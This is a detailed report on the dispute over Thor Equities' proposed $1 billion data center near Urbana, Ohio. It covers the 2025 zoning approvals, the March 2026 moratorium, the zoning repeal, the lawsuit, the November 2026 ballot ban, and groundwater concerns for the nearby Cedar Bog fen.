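# The Urbana, Ohio data center moratorium and Thor Equities' $1 billion proposal

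## The site, the developer and the approvals of 2025

In April 2025 the city council of Urbana, a small city in western Ohio, opened the city's manufacturing district to data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The New York real estate firm Thor Equities later bought about 230 acres for a project it calls the Urbana Technology Hub. Residents organized against the plan when it became public in February 2026. The council responded with a moratorium, which temporarily paused data center development, and then removed data centers from the zoning code. Thor sued. On November 3, 2026 the city's voters approved a ban on data centers with a power demand above 7.5 megawatts (MW). Voters elsewhere in the state did much the same. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026)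 reported that Ohioans had "overwhelmingly" decided to restrict huge data centers.

The dates below come from five sources. The City of Urbana (2026) gave its own chronology in a public notice dated February 26, 2026, in answer to complaints about secrecy. WYSO, the regional public radio station, compiled another in *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). The other dates come from *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* (2026) by Peak of Ohio, a local news site; *Thor Equities* by Baxtel, an industry directory; and The Marietta Times (2026).

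| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2025 | Council annexes land south of the city, zones the project site for manufacturing and permits data processing in that district | WYSO; City of Urbana |
| August 2025 | A Thor affiliate buys its first parcel | Baxtel |
| November 2025 | Council creates a Community Reinvestment Area, a zone in which it may later grant property tax breaks; the developer buys a second, larger tract | City of Urbana |
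| February 2026 | Thor submits a site plan (the detailed drawing and application for a particular building), and the city rejects it | WYSO |
| March 3, 2026 | Council adopts a 12-month moratorium | Baxtel |
| April 2026 | Council sets up a committee to study the effects of data centers | WYSO |
| June 5, 2026 | Thor buys nearly 100 more acres | Peak of Ohio |
| June 16, 2026 | Council unanimously reverses the 2025 zoning change | Peak of Ohio |
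| June 19, 2026 | Thor sues the city in federal court | Baxtel |
| Later in 2026 | Thor offers to settle, with a cap on the size of the campus | Baxtel |
| By August 2026 | Council approves a ballot measure for a permanent ban | The Marietta Times |
| November 3, 2026 | Voters approve the ban above 7.5 MW | Baxtel |

### Urbana and the companies

Urbana, the seat of Champaign County, is about 40 miles northwest of Columbus and had about 11,000 residents in the 2020 census. (Urbana, Illinois, is also in a Champaign County and has had its own, unrelated dispute over data centers.) The project site is farmland near the intersection of State Route 55 and U.S. Route 68, beside a factory of Rittal, a German maker of electrical enclosures. Most accounts use the factory as the landmark for the site.

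The city has a mayor, who was Bill Bean at the time of the 2025 approvals, and a seven-member council, some of whose members represent wards. A Director of Administration signs contracts once the council authorizes them. Annexations and zoning changes need three readings before the council, and a zoning change also needs a public hearing. Thor put the city's projected 2026 budget at about $8.8 million, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities highlights economic impact of proposed Urbana data center*. Its proposed $1 billion investment was more than 100 times that amount.

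Thor was founded in 1986 and has mostly dealt in retail, residential and industrial property, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Thor Equities Plans 460,000 Sq ft Data Center Near Urbana*. It set up a data center unit, Form8tion, in March 2023. In August 2025, the month of the first Urbana purchase, Thor announced that it had also bought 221 acres in Van Wert County, Ohio, where it hoped to deliver up to 500 MW, according to IREI's *Thor Equities Group acquires 221-acre site for data center development in Ohio* (2025).

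CyrusOne, a Texas company that builds and operates data centers, joined the project after all of the 2025 approvals. WYSU's *Urbana passes moratorium on new data centers, leaving $1B proposal in limbo* (2026) reported at the time of the March 2026 moratorium that CyrusOne had joined only "in recent weeks". According to its project page, *Urbana Technology Hub, OH*, the company has 25 years in the business and more than 60 data centers. It had recently broken ground on another Ohio building, a $150 million project in New Albany, near Columbus, according to New Albany Business' *CyrusOne Breaks Ground on New Albany Data Center* (2025). The $1 billion Urbana proposal was more than six times as expensive.

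### What Thor proposed

Thor's first public statement on the project, in February 2026, described a $1 billion private investment in a location "well-suited for infrastructure development" and promised tax revenue, careful use of water and stable electric rates. It gave few other details, and Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities releases statement about Urbana Technology Park proposal* reports that Thor supplied none when the local news site asked for more. The public learned at a city council meeting that month that the plan was for one single-story building of about 460,000 square feet. Oladimeji gives its height as roughly 40 feet.

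The City of New Albany's *Data Center Basics* describes a data center as a front office, some employee amenities and a wide-open room of server racks arranged like grocery store shelves. Who rents the racks and for what matters more to a host city, but the companies disclosed little about either. Thor said the servers would support cloud storage, video streaming, online services and other everyday applications. CyrusOne's examples were smartphones, films, email, telehealth appointments and emergency services. Neither company's description mentions artificial intelligence, nor does the city's notice, but AI use remains possible because neither company has named the tenant. CyrusOne writes that confidentiality agreements prevent it from disclosing customer information, while the city's notice denies that anyone signed a non-disclosure agreement. The two statements are compatible if the notice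 refers to agreements with the city and CyrusOne is referring to its own customer contracts.

Opponents called the project "hyperscale", the industry's word for a very large data center, usually one drawing tens or hundreds of megawatts. McCormac (2026) used the term in *Cedar Bog update*, a blog post about the wetland preserve within two miles of the site. The building would qualify by floor area. CU-CitizenAccess (2026), a news site covering Champaign County, Illinois, puts an average data center at 20,000 to 100,000 square feet and hyperscale ones generally above that range, and the Urbana building would be more than four times the upper figure. But floor area is only a rough guide to power demand. Thor's plan for Kingston, Georgia, which Baxtel lists at the same $1 billion and at 150 MW, may be a closer comparison. If Urbana's cost per megawatt were similar, its demand would be well inside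 the hyperscale range and about twenty times the limit that voters later set.

### From farmland to M-1

Urbana's M-1 district is its zone for light manufacturing. The zoning code lists the district's permitted uses, which do not need special approval by the council. A landowner who wants to build one of them has to satisfy the code, but does not have to persuade elected officials that it belongs there. Most of the later argument depends on this rule. The council had its chance to decide whether it wanted data centers south of the city when it wrote the list, ten months before residents saw a proposal.

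The land was outside the city when the process began. In September 2024 the Champaign Economic Partnership, acting as the county's agent, signed a real estate purchase agreement with Highland Realty, according to Peak of Ohio's *County Commissioners address public concerns over proposed Urbana data center*. On November 19, 2024 the city council held the first reading of Ordinance 4612-24, which authorized a pre-annexation agreement with Urbana0624C, LLC. The city identifies that company as Highland. Council members had the agreement in their packets at all three readings. According to the city, it named Highland as the developer and stated an intention to buy the land for "future development". The council passed the ordinance 5–0 on December 17 and voted the same evening on the services the city would provide to the land and on buffers between land uses.

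How Thor replaced Highland is less clear. The city's notice uses only "the developer" for both Highland in 2024 and the buyer of the land in 2025.

The annexation petition covered nine parcels and about 220 acres in Urbana Township. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Council hosts hearing and discusses changes to ordinances* lists the petitioners as Organ Farms, LLC; a company called Urbana Health Facilities; the governing board of the Madison-Champaign Educational Service Center; and the county commissioners. The commissioners therefore asked for annexation as owners and also acted on the petition themselves, on January 14, 2025.

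On April 1, 2025 the annexation came back to the city council for acceptance, and a group of zoning ordinances came with it. The ones that bear on the project were these:

- Ordinance 4619-25 accepted the annexation.
- Ordinance 4620-25 added a definition to the zoning code for "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services". It also defined car washes, dog washes and transportation terminals.
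- Ordinance 4621-25 made that computing category a principally permitted use in the manufacturing district. It also relaxed height limits for larger parcels next to housing and removed a requirement on land use intensity.
- Ordinance 4623-25 allowed fences of up to eight feet in front of buildings in M-1.
- Ordinance 4624-25 set a parking formula for the new use.
- Ordinance 4625-25 placed the nine annexed parcels on the city's zoning map. The project site became M-1.

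The definition, as the city quotes it, covers establishments "primarily engaged in providing computing infrastructure", along with data processing and web hosting. It does not use the phrase "data center" or limit floor area or power, so a server room in an old workshop and a campus of several hundred megawatts were the same use under the code.

According to the city, no one from the public commented on the definition or the new permitted use at the council's public hearing on April 15. The council passed all six ordinances 7–0 on April 22, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council meets for third time in April*. A data center developer needed all three of the main steps. Annexation brought the fields under city zoning, the map put the site in M-1, and Ordinance 4621-25 allowed data processing in M-1. The city expected the annexation to take effect on or after May 23.

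Thor did not yet own the land annexed that night, although WYSO, drawing partly on Thor's legal complaint, describes it as Thor's property. The first purchase came four months later. The city also places the purchase after the two ordinances, saying the developer bought "in reliance on" them.

### What officials knew

The city's notice is headed as a response to allegations of a lack of transparency to council, so the charge was partly that officials had withheld information from the council itself. The city responds mostly on procedure, saying that every vote took place in an open meeting, that members had the documents in their packets, and that no council member asked at any of the three readings what the computing definition referred to. It also openly explains the reason for the change. Someone had raised a data center as a possibility in early conversations about an industrial park,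 and the city's ordinances had no definitions that would cover one. At least some city officials therefore had a data center in mind when they brought the amendment forward.

The notice shows that staff presented Ordinance 4620-25 to the council as adding a definition for "computing infrastructure providers" and offered to answer questions. It does not show that they told the seven part-time legislators a billion-dollar server campus might follow. A week before the final vote, Peak of Ohio's report of the April 15 hearing described the parking formula as one for "the new use involving data centers", but this appeared under the eighth of nine ordinances. It is hard to call this concealment, though a neighbor of the site would hardly have recognized it as notice.

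Data centers came up on November 4, 2025, during the council's debate on the Community Reinvestment Area. A city official named Feinstein reminded members that they had approved data centers through the zoning ordinances in April. Councilman Thackery said that people had come to him with concerns about a data center, and that if the worry was a "megaproject", the council could turn it down when someone proposed it. The council could have rejected a tax agreement, which would have needed its consent, but probably not the building itself, because a permitted use does not come to the council for a vote. Councilwoman Amy Jumper asked whether the council could strike the language on megaprojects, and Feinstein answered that doing so would not keep one away.

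The county commissioners gave a different account of how the project began in a February 2026 letter to city officials and the press. They wrote that they were first approached in March 2024 about selling land for an industrial park, and that nobody told them then that a data center was under consideration. The city's version also starts with an industrial park. The two accounts differ on whether the data center came up, or possibly only on when and with whom. The commissioners' statement covers March 2024, but not what they had learned by January 2025, when they acted on the annexation petition. At a public meeting soon after the letter, commissioners Nino Vitale and Tim Cassady said they were looking for ways to cancel the county's land agreement.

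Thor's account is the least ambiguous. In Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* (2026), the company says it worked with city officials for more than a year and that the city changed its code specifically to permit data centers. The complaint, as quoted by WYSO, refers to "successive and deliberate actions" by the city. By then Thor had an interest in that reading, because its case depended on having relied on the city. In February, the city had its own interest in showing that the council knew what it was voting for, though the more firmly it made that point, the more it helped Thor. However, the notice also says that the city had signed no contract with the developer beyond the pre-annexation agreement, and that it had not received a completed site plan or any other document showing plans for a data center. On the evidence so far, it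 is most likely that city staff wrote the 2025 zoning with a data center in mind and that the council voted for it without having seen a written plan for one.

### The land and the question of scale

In August 2025, Thor's affiliates bought a 47.6-acre parcel at the corner of the two highways for just over $2 million. A local newspaper's report of that sale first set residents speculating about a data center, according to Oladimeji. In November, the affiliates bought a second tract of just over 80 acres for just over $3 million. Peak of Ohio puts the total for the two at about 133 acres. The sellers were private owners, not the city or the county.

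Thor made its last purchase at an odd time. On June 5, 2026, it paid Organ Farms about $3.4 million for nearly 100 more acres. The moratorium was three months old, and the Planning Commission had already voted 7–0 in favor of taking data centers out of M-1. Eleven days later the council voted for the repeal. The new land could have given the site another entrance from U.S. Route 68, and Peak of Ohio reported that the purchase raised questions among residents. The purchase may have completed an older contract, since Organ Farms had joined the annexation petition in 2024, or it may equally have been a bet on winning in court. When Thor submitted its site plan in February, it owned roughly 133 of the 230 acres it later described, and it bought the rest knowing that the city had turned against the project. The three purchases total about $8.5 million, less than half of the $19.6 million that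 Thor says it has put into the project.

A single-story building of 460,000 square feet covers about 10.6 acres, which is 8% of the land Thor held at the end of 2025 and under 5% of the full 230 acres. Some of the remaining land would be needed for generators, electrical equipment and parking, and some for setbacks from property lines, which CyrusOne lists among its measures against noise. But the setbacks would have to be very large to use up 220 acres, and residents could fairly ask what the rest was for.

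A project overview from the city suggested a single structure, but the companies' statements suggested there would be more. Thor's announcement of its project website, reprinted in Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities launch website to share data center project information*, described a "modern data center campus". CyrusOne wrote on its own page that employment would grow as the campus "expands over time with additional buildings". It also spread the $1 billion "across multiple phases", whereas Thor had attached the same sum to the one facility of 460,000 square feet. The line about additional buildings could be boilerplate, since parts of CyrusOne's page are plainly template text. The construction timeline is filler Latin, and the scholarships are for residents of Bosque County, Texas.

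Thor's later conduct makes that doubtful. Baxtel lists the 460,000 square feet as a first phase and reports that the settlement Thor offered after suing would have capped the campus at 2 million square feet. That is more than four times the size of the building Urbana's residents first heard about. If built on one story, it would cover about 46 acres, a fifth of the site.

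## The March 2026 meeting and the 12-month moratorium

Residents suspected that a data center was coming before anyone showed them plans for a 460,000-square-foot building. When one of them complained about a lack of transparency at a council meeting, apparently in January 2026, Mayor Bean answered that nobody had discussed definitive plans for a data center. Councilman Cledis Scott explained that the council would not vote on a project if the city's Planning Commission approved it and the developer wanted no tax abatement. He told residents to take their opinions to the commission, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council met with data center questions*.

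Scott was describing the effect of the council's 2025 vote to make data centers a permitted use. A moratorium would give the council back some control without a full rewrite of the zoning code. Members discussed the idea on February 3, and Law Director Mark Feinstein, who had reminded the council in November that it had already approved data centers, agreed to draft a moratorium for the next regular meeting. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council mulls moratorium for potential data center* reports that a local business owner objected that evening, worried that the project would take land that people had expected other businesses to expand onto.

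### The plan becomes public

The council received the details of the Urbana Technology Hub on February 17, with about 50 residents present. The details probably came on paper or through city staff, since members later asked why the companies had not sent anyone sooner. The proposal included an earthen berm to hide the building from U.S. Route 68, a loop road between the two highways, and promises about jobs, taxes, noise, water and electric bills.

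At the same meeting, the council voted 5–2 to take Feinstein's moratorium off the agenda. Peak of Ohio's *Data center talk stirs controversy at Urbana City Council meeting* gives no reason for the vote. The council never voted on the moratorium itself, so it did not strictly reject it, but the project could go ahead in the meantime.

Many residents complained about transparency. Some doubted that the information was accurate or complete, and others asked who would enforce the developer's commitments and whether tax abatements would benefit the community. Several speakers said they supported economic growth but were unsure whether a data center fit the city's long-term plans.

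Bean replied that growth had been his priority since he took office in 2011. He rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that every vote had been public, an argument the city's notice later repeated. He also said that nobody had guaranteed a specific development when the city annexed the land, and that significant public concern had emerged only recently. The last point is true but a weak defense, since residents had seen no proposal to be concerned about.

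The school district's experience supports the residents here. Urbana's elementary and junior high school is across the street from the site. In October 2025 the district's treasurer spoke at a council meeting about tax-break zones and praised the city's communication, according to the City of Urbana. But the Springfield News-Sun's *Urbana neighbors, Cedar Bog advocates push back against data center* reports that Superintendent Charles Thiel said the district first learned of the data center from local media. The district contacted the city after hearing that someone had told a meeting the schools would receive $2.8 million. The city answered that it would notify the district if negotiations over a tax agreement began. Ordinary residents had little chance of knowing about the project if a public body that was following the tax question closely did not.

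### Opponents organize

On February 19 the county commissioners met with a room full of residents. Erin Patton, an Urbana business owner who started the Facebook group "Champaign County Ohio Against Data Centers", had asked for a meeting. Peak of Ohio reports that speakers included representatives of Cedar Bog, a nearby wetland preserve, and Vancrest, a nursing home down the street from the site.

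Patton's immediate aim was to end the county's contract to sell 94.11 acres to Highland's company, Urbana0624C, for $35,000 an acre, or about $3.3 million. The buyer had not yet given notice that it would close. Patton argued that nobody pays that price for land to farm it. Her inference was reasonable, because Thor paid roughly $34,000 to $42,000 an acre in its three purchases nearby. Commissioner Tim Cassady said he also wanted to end the agreement but warned against "false hope", because the contract bound the county as firmly as it bound the buyer.

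Four days later, a crowd overflowed into the hallway at a Planning Commission meeting. Stephanie Truelove, who sat on both the commission and the council, pointed out that the data center was not on the agenda. Some residents had come because the agenda named a property owner who they knew had earlier sold parcels to the developers. One of them, Summer Woodburn, lives about a mile from the site and had moved from Florida to raise her children on a farm. She told WHIO-TV (2026), a Dayton station, that the city and developers had not been fully transparent. The city published its notice denying secrecy three days after the meeting.

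By then opponents had two petitions on Change.org, both created on February 20. *No Data Centers in Champaign County, Ohio!* (the "county petition") objected mainly to the location, near a school, a nursing home and condominiums, and demanded disclosure of tax incentives and environmental studies. *Stop the data center from opening in Urbana* (the "Urbana petition") gave more space to Cedar Bog and asked the city to consider other sites.

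Reported signature counts vary widely, mostly because there were two petitions. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project* gives the highest figure.

| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Source | Petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of March 3 meeting | Over 4,000 | WYSO | County petition |
| Report of March 3 meeting | Nearly 8,000 | Peak of Ohio | Probably both, added together |
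| March 6 | 4,558 | McCormac | County petition |
| Mid-April | 6,194 | The petition's own page | County petition |
| Late August | 3,998 | The petition's own page | Urbana petition |

McCormac did not say which petition had 4,558 signatures, but it must have been the county petition, because the Urbana petition still had fewer than 4,000 in August. He added that "several thousand" people had signed the other one. Peak of Ohio attributed nearly 8,000 signatures to a single petition, but neither petition had that many in early March. The two together would have had about that number.

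Adding the two petitions' totals double-counts anyone who signed both. Signers also did not have to live in Urbana. The Urbana petition invited supporters "from across the globe", and McCormac shared a link to one of the petitions on his nature blog. The totals show that opposition spread quickly, within two weeks of the February 17 meeting, but they are a poor guide to the share of city residents who opposed the project.

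### The March 3 meeting

The moratorium returned to the agenda because council members pushed to reconsider it and Feinstein, as law director, had the authority to put it back. Expecting a crowd, the city held the meeting at the Champaign County Community Center, which has a 200-seat auditorium. In *Urbana residents fight proposed data center near Cedar Bog*, McCormac (2026) estimated that 300 to 400 people came and filled the adjoining rooms and corridors; his blog post puts the number at about 400. McCormac is a naturalist who went to testify about the preserve, so he was not a neutral observer, but other reports also describe an overflowing hall. Some people held signs asking for a yes vote.

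Company representatives spoke before the vote. Raj Vohra, Thor's head of investments, said he hoped there was no need for a moratorium "because we followed the process in place" and complied with the zoning rules. Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne said the company took its responsibilities seriously and would meet neighbors and local stakeholders in the coming weeks. Some in the audience doubted his assurances about water use and electric bills.

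The companies told the council that they had begun evaluating the land in mid-2025, for a data center or some other industrial use, and that by the end of the year they had "high-level confidence" that a data center could operate there with little or no effect on the community. By their account, the evaluation began after the council changed the zoning in April 2025, so the data center that city staff had in mind then was probably not yet Thor's. Thor spent about $5 million on its first two tracts while it was still assessing the site.

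Council members asked why the companies had come forward only after public concern grew. They also asked what the developers would do if the moratorium passed, and the developers did not say, according to WYSO.

Amy Jumper argued for the pause. She spoke mainly about the council's duty to the people who had elected it and said little about data centers themselves. "Our responsibility isn't about moving quickly, it's about doing what's right," she said. Members could accept this argument without deciding whether the project was good. It also suited a council that had unanimously approved the 2025 zoning and would have found it awkward to attack the project outright.

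The council then voted 6–1 for the moratorium, before hearing any resident comments. Only two members had opposed removing the measure from the agenda on February 17, so at least four of the five who removed it must have voted for it two weeks later. McCormac credits public opposition for the result, which is the most likely explanation. The companies had given the council more information by then, but most of it was meant to persuade members that a pause was unnecessary.

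Audra Bean, an at-large member and the wife of Mayor Bean, cast the dissenting vote. McCormac, who calls the mayor "a major advocate for the data center", reports no reason for her vote, and neither do the local news accounts. The mayor said afterward that the moratorium gave everyone time to evaluate the project and was a good "learning experience".

WHIO-TV (2026) reported the vote as 7–1, citing a social media post. That is almost certainly a mistake, since the council has seven voting members and the other accounts all give the vote as 6–1. The extra vote may have come from counting the council president, whom McCormac seems to include in his count of eight council members.

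More than 30 people, aged 13 to 91, spoke after the vote for up to five minutes each. McCormac heard nobody speak in favor of the data center. The comments came too late to affect the vote, but the crowd's presence probably influenced it. The companies' representatives, who had just offered to meet anyone with concerns, left before the speakers finished.

The Ohio Environmental Council Action Fund, a statewide advocacy group, submitted written testimony for the meeting, *Potential Impacts to Cedar Bog National Natural Landmark*. In it, the group's senior attorney, Johnson (2026), urged the council to stop all data center approvals until scientific study had shown that the preserve would be safe. He also asked it to wait for the findings of a statewide study commission proposed in House Bill 646, a Republican bill that Urbana's state representative had co-sponsored and that had just passed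 a committee vote. The council's moratorium would instead end on a set date, whether or not anyone had shown the preserve to be safe.

### What the moratorium stops

The resolution bars new data centers of more than 10,000 square feet inside the city limits for 12 months but exempts existing facilities. During the year the city is supposed to study the effects on water, electricity, noise, the environment and property values, and to decide whether it needs new regulations. Peak of Ohio reports that the council can end the moratorium early or extend it.

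The moratorium added a size threshold, which the 2025 zoning definition lacked. Thor's building would be 46 times the limit, but the moratorium would also stop much smaller projects, since the average data center has at least 20,000 square feet, according to CU-CitizenAccess. A small server room could still go ahead. The limit applies to floor area, unlike the limit on power demand that voters approved in November.

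The measure took effect as soon as the mayor signed it. Peak of Ohio does not give the council's reason for the urgency. An obvious one is that data centers were still a permitted use in the M-1 district, so a developer could have filed an application during any delay and claimed a vested right to be judged by the zoning in force on the filing date. The moratorium stopped the city from acting on that zoning for a year but did not change it. Without further action by the council, Thor could have returned in March 2027 under the same rules.

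In October 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the village of Lordstown did not have to consider a data center proposal after adopting a moratorium, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). The ruling strengthens the position of municipalities that adopt moratoriums, and it helps Urbana with applications filed during the pause. It may not apply to Thor's site plan, however. WYSO's chronology dates the plan to February, before the council acted, while the city wrote on February 26 that it had not received a completed one.

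Opponents treated the pause as time to prepare. Patton told the Springfield News-Sun that she was relieved to have "breathing room" and that the next step was to find out whether officials could undo the zoning. Judy Page, president of the Cedar Bog Association, said her group would commission studies and consult water officials and data center experts.

### The study committee

In the same week as the vote, the city's administration announced a committee to study data centers. The City of Urbana said in a press release that the committee would have seats for residents, city staff, the council, the county commissioners' office, the city schools and Cedar Bog. Spencer Mitchell, the Director of Administration, said several factors needed further study to protect residents' quality of life, according to the Springfield News-Sun's *Urbana forms oversight committee to study proposed $1B data center*.

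The council then took over the idea. On March 17 it approved creating a committee with a similar membership, plus Vancrest, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council to lead in formation of a data center committee*. Neither list includes Thor or CyrusOne. The announcements name institutions but not their representatives.

The city council set out the committee's work at a special meeting on March 31. Each member was to take one subject, research comparable projects and report back. The subjects included water supply and pressure, the electrical grid, traffic, public safety, farming, jobs and the city's finances. The committee would also review the moratorium itself. According to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council sets framework for committee to study data center impact*, the aim was "apples-to-apples" comparisons with similar facilities, especially those with similar cooling systems.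 That would have been difficult because the committee had no final design for the Urbana building and could not be sure which facilities were similar.

The committee scheduled its first meeting for April 13 and soon adopted a mission statement. In it, the committee promised a "balanced study" of impacts and benefits and said it would recommend "specific, measurable standards" that any data center in Urbana would have to meet. The committee thus assumed that the city might still accept a data center on the right terms.

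The council started repealing the zoning that allowed data centers without waiting for those terms. It voted unanimously to do so on April 21, eight days after the date set for the committee's first meeting, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council takes action on data center zoning ordinances*. WYSO's *Urbana begins walking back zoning changes that permitted data centers* (2026) reports that the committee still had a meeting planned for May 12. The council completed the repeal on June 16, after which the standards the committee was meant to write would have had little use. Peak of Ohio's account of that vote mentions the Planning Commission's recommendation and months of public opposition but no committee findings, and there is no sign that the committee published any before the repeal.

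### Expiry in March 2027

The moratorium expires in early March 2027, 12 months after it took effect. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the council had extended it or ended it early. The council has had little reason to do either, since the end of the moratorium would not by itself reopen the site to Thor while the June repeal and the November ban are in place. An extension would matter more if a court set aside the repeal or the ban before March.

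## Cedar Bog and the groundwater question

According to McCormac, most of the people who spoke after the March 3 vote mentioned Cedar Bog, the wetland preserve southwest of the site. They feared that a data center would use up or pollute the groundwater that sustains it. The developers replied that the building would use about as much water each day as 12 homes. If that is right, it largely answers the concern about pumping, which McCormac stressed most. But a large building can also affect groundwater in ways that have little to do with how much water it uses, and some of those probably matter more.

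### How the fen works

Despite its name, Cedar Bog is a fen, a wetland that gets its water mainly from the ground rather than rain. Terry Jaworski, a former site manager, told the travel site Touring Ohio that a bog is an old pond that moss has gradually filled, while springs feed a fen. The preserve covers about 450 acres. Peak of Ohio's *Cedar Bog* describes it as a remnant of a 7,000-acre wetland complex, most of which settlers drained for farmland. The Ohio History Connection, the state's historical society, is responsible for the preserve, and the nonprofit Cedar Bog Association runs it.

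The spring water at Cedar Bog stays at 50 to 55 degrees Fahrenheit, according to the Springfield News-Sun. Shallow groundwater generally stays close to the average annual air temperature, which was 49.3 degrees at Urbana from 1961 to 1990. That figure comes from *Ground Water Pollution Potential of Champaign County, Ohio* (Jones, 1995), a report for the Ohio Department of Natural Resources. The July average was 72.3 degrees, so the springs are about 20 degrees cooler than the air in midsummer. *A Natural History Study of the Vascular Flora of Cedar Bog* (Frederick, 1974) used weather data from 1963 to 1969 to show that the fen is cooler than the land around it and has a shorter frost-free season. Plants that normally grow in northern Michigan or Canada have survived there since the glaciers retreated.

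The water is also rich in lime because it passes through gravel made mostly of limestone and dolomite pebbles. The lime affects some plants much as a drought would, which helps western prairie species persist beside the northern ones.

More than 520 native plant species grow in the preserve, over a quarter of Ohio's total. Among them, McCormac counts three endangered species, nine threatened and 14 potentially threatened or on a watch list. Prairie valerian, which botanists discovered at Cedar Bog in 1838, has only one other small population in the state. The showy lady's slipper, a large pink and white orchid, draws visitors every June. The rare animals include the massasauga rattlesnake, the spotted turtle and a small dragonfly called the elfin skimmer.

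WVXU, a Cincinnati public radio station, and Appalachia Ohio Alliance's *Cedar Run Preserve* both report that the fen has about 40% of Ohio's rare and endangered plant species. That figure is hard to reconcile with McCormac's count of 26 species, because it would mean the whole state had only about 65 such species, which is implausibly few. The fen's importance does not depend on the percentage. McCormac reports in *Ohio's iconic Cedar Bog threatened by proposed data center* (2026) that the fen scored 45.4 on a plant quality index he helped write, higher than any other Ohio habitat he knows of.

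### Where the water comes from

The water table in most of the Mad River valley is about 10 feet below the surface, too deep to produce springs. *Geologic Conditions Essential for the Perpetuation of Cedar Bog, Champaign County, Ohio* (Forsyth, 1974) explains why the fen is an exception. Glacial meltwater left gravel at different heights around Urbana. The fen sits on the lowest deposit, which fills the valley floor. A higher one, the Urbana Outwash, underlies much of the city and ends at a bluff about a mile northeast of the fen, where the river cut it away.

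Rain that soaks into the higher gravel flows south underground, leaves through the cut edge and joins the groundwater already in the valley. The extra water raises the water table by 10 to 15 feet for about a mile from the bluff. At Cedar Bog, this rise is just enough to bring the water table to the surface, and springs emerge along the foot of a low slope on the fen's east side.

Forsyth used well records to draw contours of the water table. Groundwater flows from high contours to low ones, and hers showed the fen's shallow water coming from the east and northeast, not from the north down the valley. *Sr/Sr Ratios in Ground Water in and around Cedar Bog, Ohio* (1993) compared strontium isotopes, which vary with the rock that water has passed through, in 57 samples. The study could not match the water to a single deposit, but it supported Forsyth's conclusion, finding that the fen's supply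 most likely comes from the northeast.

Geologists have disagreed about whether deeper groundwater also feeds the springs. Benjamin Richard argued that water under pressure in a buried valley contributes to them, which Forsyth thought very unlikely. A 1973 study that she quotes found both a shallow local supply and a deep regional one. Sheets and Yost measured water levels in 80 bedrock wells for a 1994 U.S. Geological Survey study, *Ground-Water Contribution from the Silurian/Devonian Carbonate Aquifer to the Mad River Valley*, and found that regional groundwater flows toward the valley. A deep contribution would make the fen somewhat less dependent on the land immediately northeast of it.

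Thor's site is to the northeast, so its groundwater most likely flows toward the preserve. The site also seems to lie beyond the cut edge, on or near the gravel that feeds the springs, and the Springfield News-Sun places it over the recharge area, where rain replenishes the aquifer. However, none of these studies traced a path from Thor's parcels to the springs, and some of the water under the site could flow past the fen to the river.

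McCormac and WYSO put the distance at about 1.5 miles, WVXU at "within two miles" and the Springfield News-Sun at two. Much of the difference could come from the choice of end points, since the preserve would be more than 0.8 miles across and the Thor site about 0.6 if both properties were square. In Page, *Urgent Request on Opposition to Data Center in Urbana, OH*, the association's president also gives two miles, but for the land the county had contracted to sell to Highland's company, not the parcels Thor had bought.

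### The preserve's defenders

Judy Page told the Springfield News-Sun that a change in the water's quantity, temperature or acidity would be devastating and that "there's no redos on this, no remediation." She concluded that the association could not risk trusting the developers and waiting for results. Madison Sheppard, the preserve manager (Peak of Ohio calls her Madison Brown), told WYSO that any change in water quality, quantity or temperature drastically alters the fen's hydrology and therefore its plants and wildlife.

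Forsyth's paper supports this argument well. Drainage ditches had already lowered the water table and shrunk the fen, and she warned that slightly deeper ditches or more wells might stop the flow altogether. She also named sun-warmed surface water, salt and mud as threats. She wrote more than 50 years before the data center proposal, so she had no stake in the present dispute. Sheppard's "any change" is probably too strong, because the fen has survived wet and dry years. But those swings were temporary, and a permanent drop of the same size might leave the rare plants nowhere to recover from.

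Page also calls the aquifer the most productive and most vulnerable in Ohio. Jones's report supports the general point but not the ranking, since it covers only Champaign County. It scores land on seven factors, including depth to water, soil and aquifer permeability. A higher score means a pollutant spilled on the surface could reach groundwater more easily. Scores range from 60 to 204 across the county and from 112 to 200 for its outwash, so some of this gravel is among the county's most vulnerable land.

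McCormac's case is more specific but weaker. In February he wrote that the data center would draw "LOTS of water" directly from the fen's aquifer, and in March he wrote that it would "undoubtedly" tap the aquifer. He is an authority on the plants, but he gave no source for the project's water plans, and a high-volume supply would contradict the developers' stated plans for the project.

### The 12-homes figure

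Thor first promised only to use water carefully, then specified closed-loop cooling. In a closed loop, the same liquid repeatedly carries heat from the servers to a sealed cooler, which releases the heat to the outside air. Evaporative systems remove heat by letting water evaporate, so they need a continuous fresh supply. Closed-loop systems usually consume more electricity, according to KSL's *Closed-loop cooling systems save water but can be a drain on electricity*.

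Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne presented the 12-home comparison to the council on March 3. McCormac equates 300,000 gallons a day with the use of about 1,000 households, or 300 gallons per household. At that rate, 12 homes use 3,600 gallons a day, or 2.5 gallons a minute, which adds up to about 1.3 million gallons a year.

The accounts of the dispute do not include the city's daily pumping, but household use can serve as a rough substitute. At 2.5 people per home, Urbana's 11,000 residents would fill about 4,400 homes. At 300 gallons a day per home, they would use about 1.3 million gallons a day, not counting factories, schools and businesses. The data center would add less than 0.3% to that.

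The claim is also far below the figures that WYSU (2025) collected for other data centers. It is low even compared with kitchen and restroom use at Project Jupiter, Oracle's much larger closed-loop campus in New Mexico. Oracle (2026) expects that use to be about 20,000 gallons of drinking water a day.

| Use | Gallons a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Urbana data center, as claimed | 3,600 | WVXU, at 300 gallons per home |
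| Office use at Project Jupiter | 20,000 | Oracle |
| Midsized data center | 300,000 | McCormac |
| Amazon data center in Jerome Township, Ohio, on its worst day | 350,000 | WYSU |
| Large Meta data center in Georgia | Up to 500,000 | WYSU |
| Large hyperscale data center | Over 1 million | Johnson |
| Urbana's households | 1.3 million | Estimate above |

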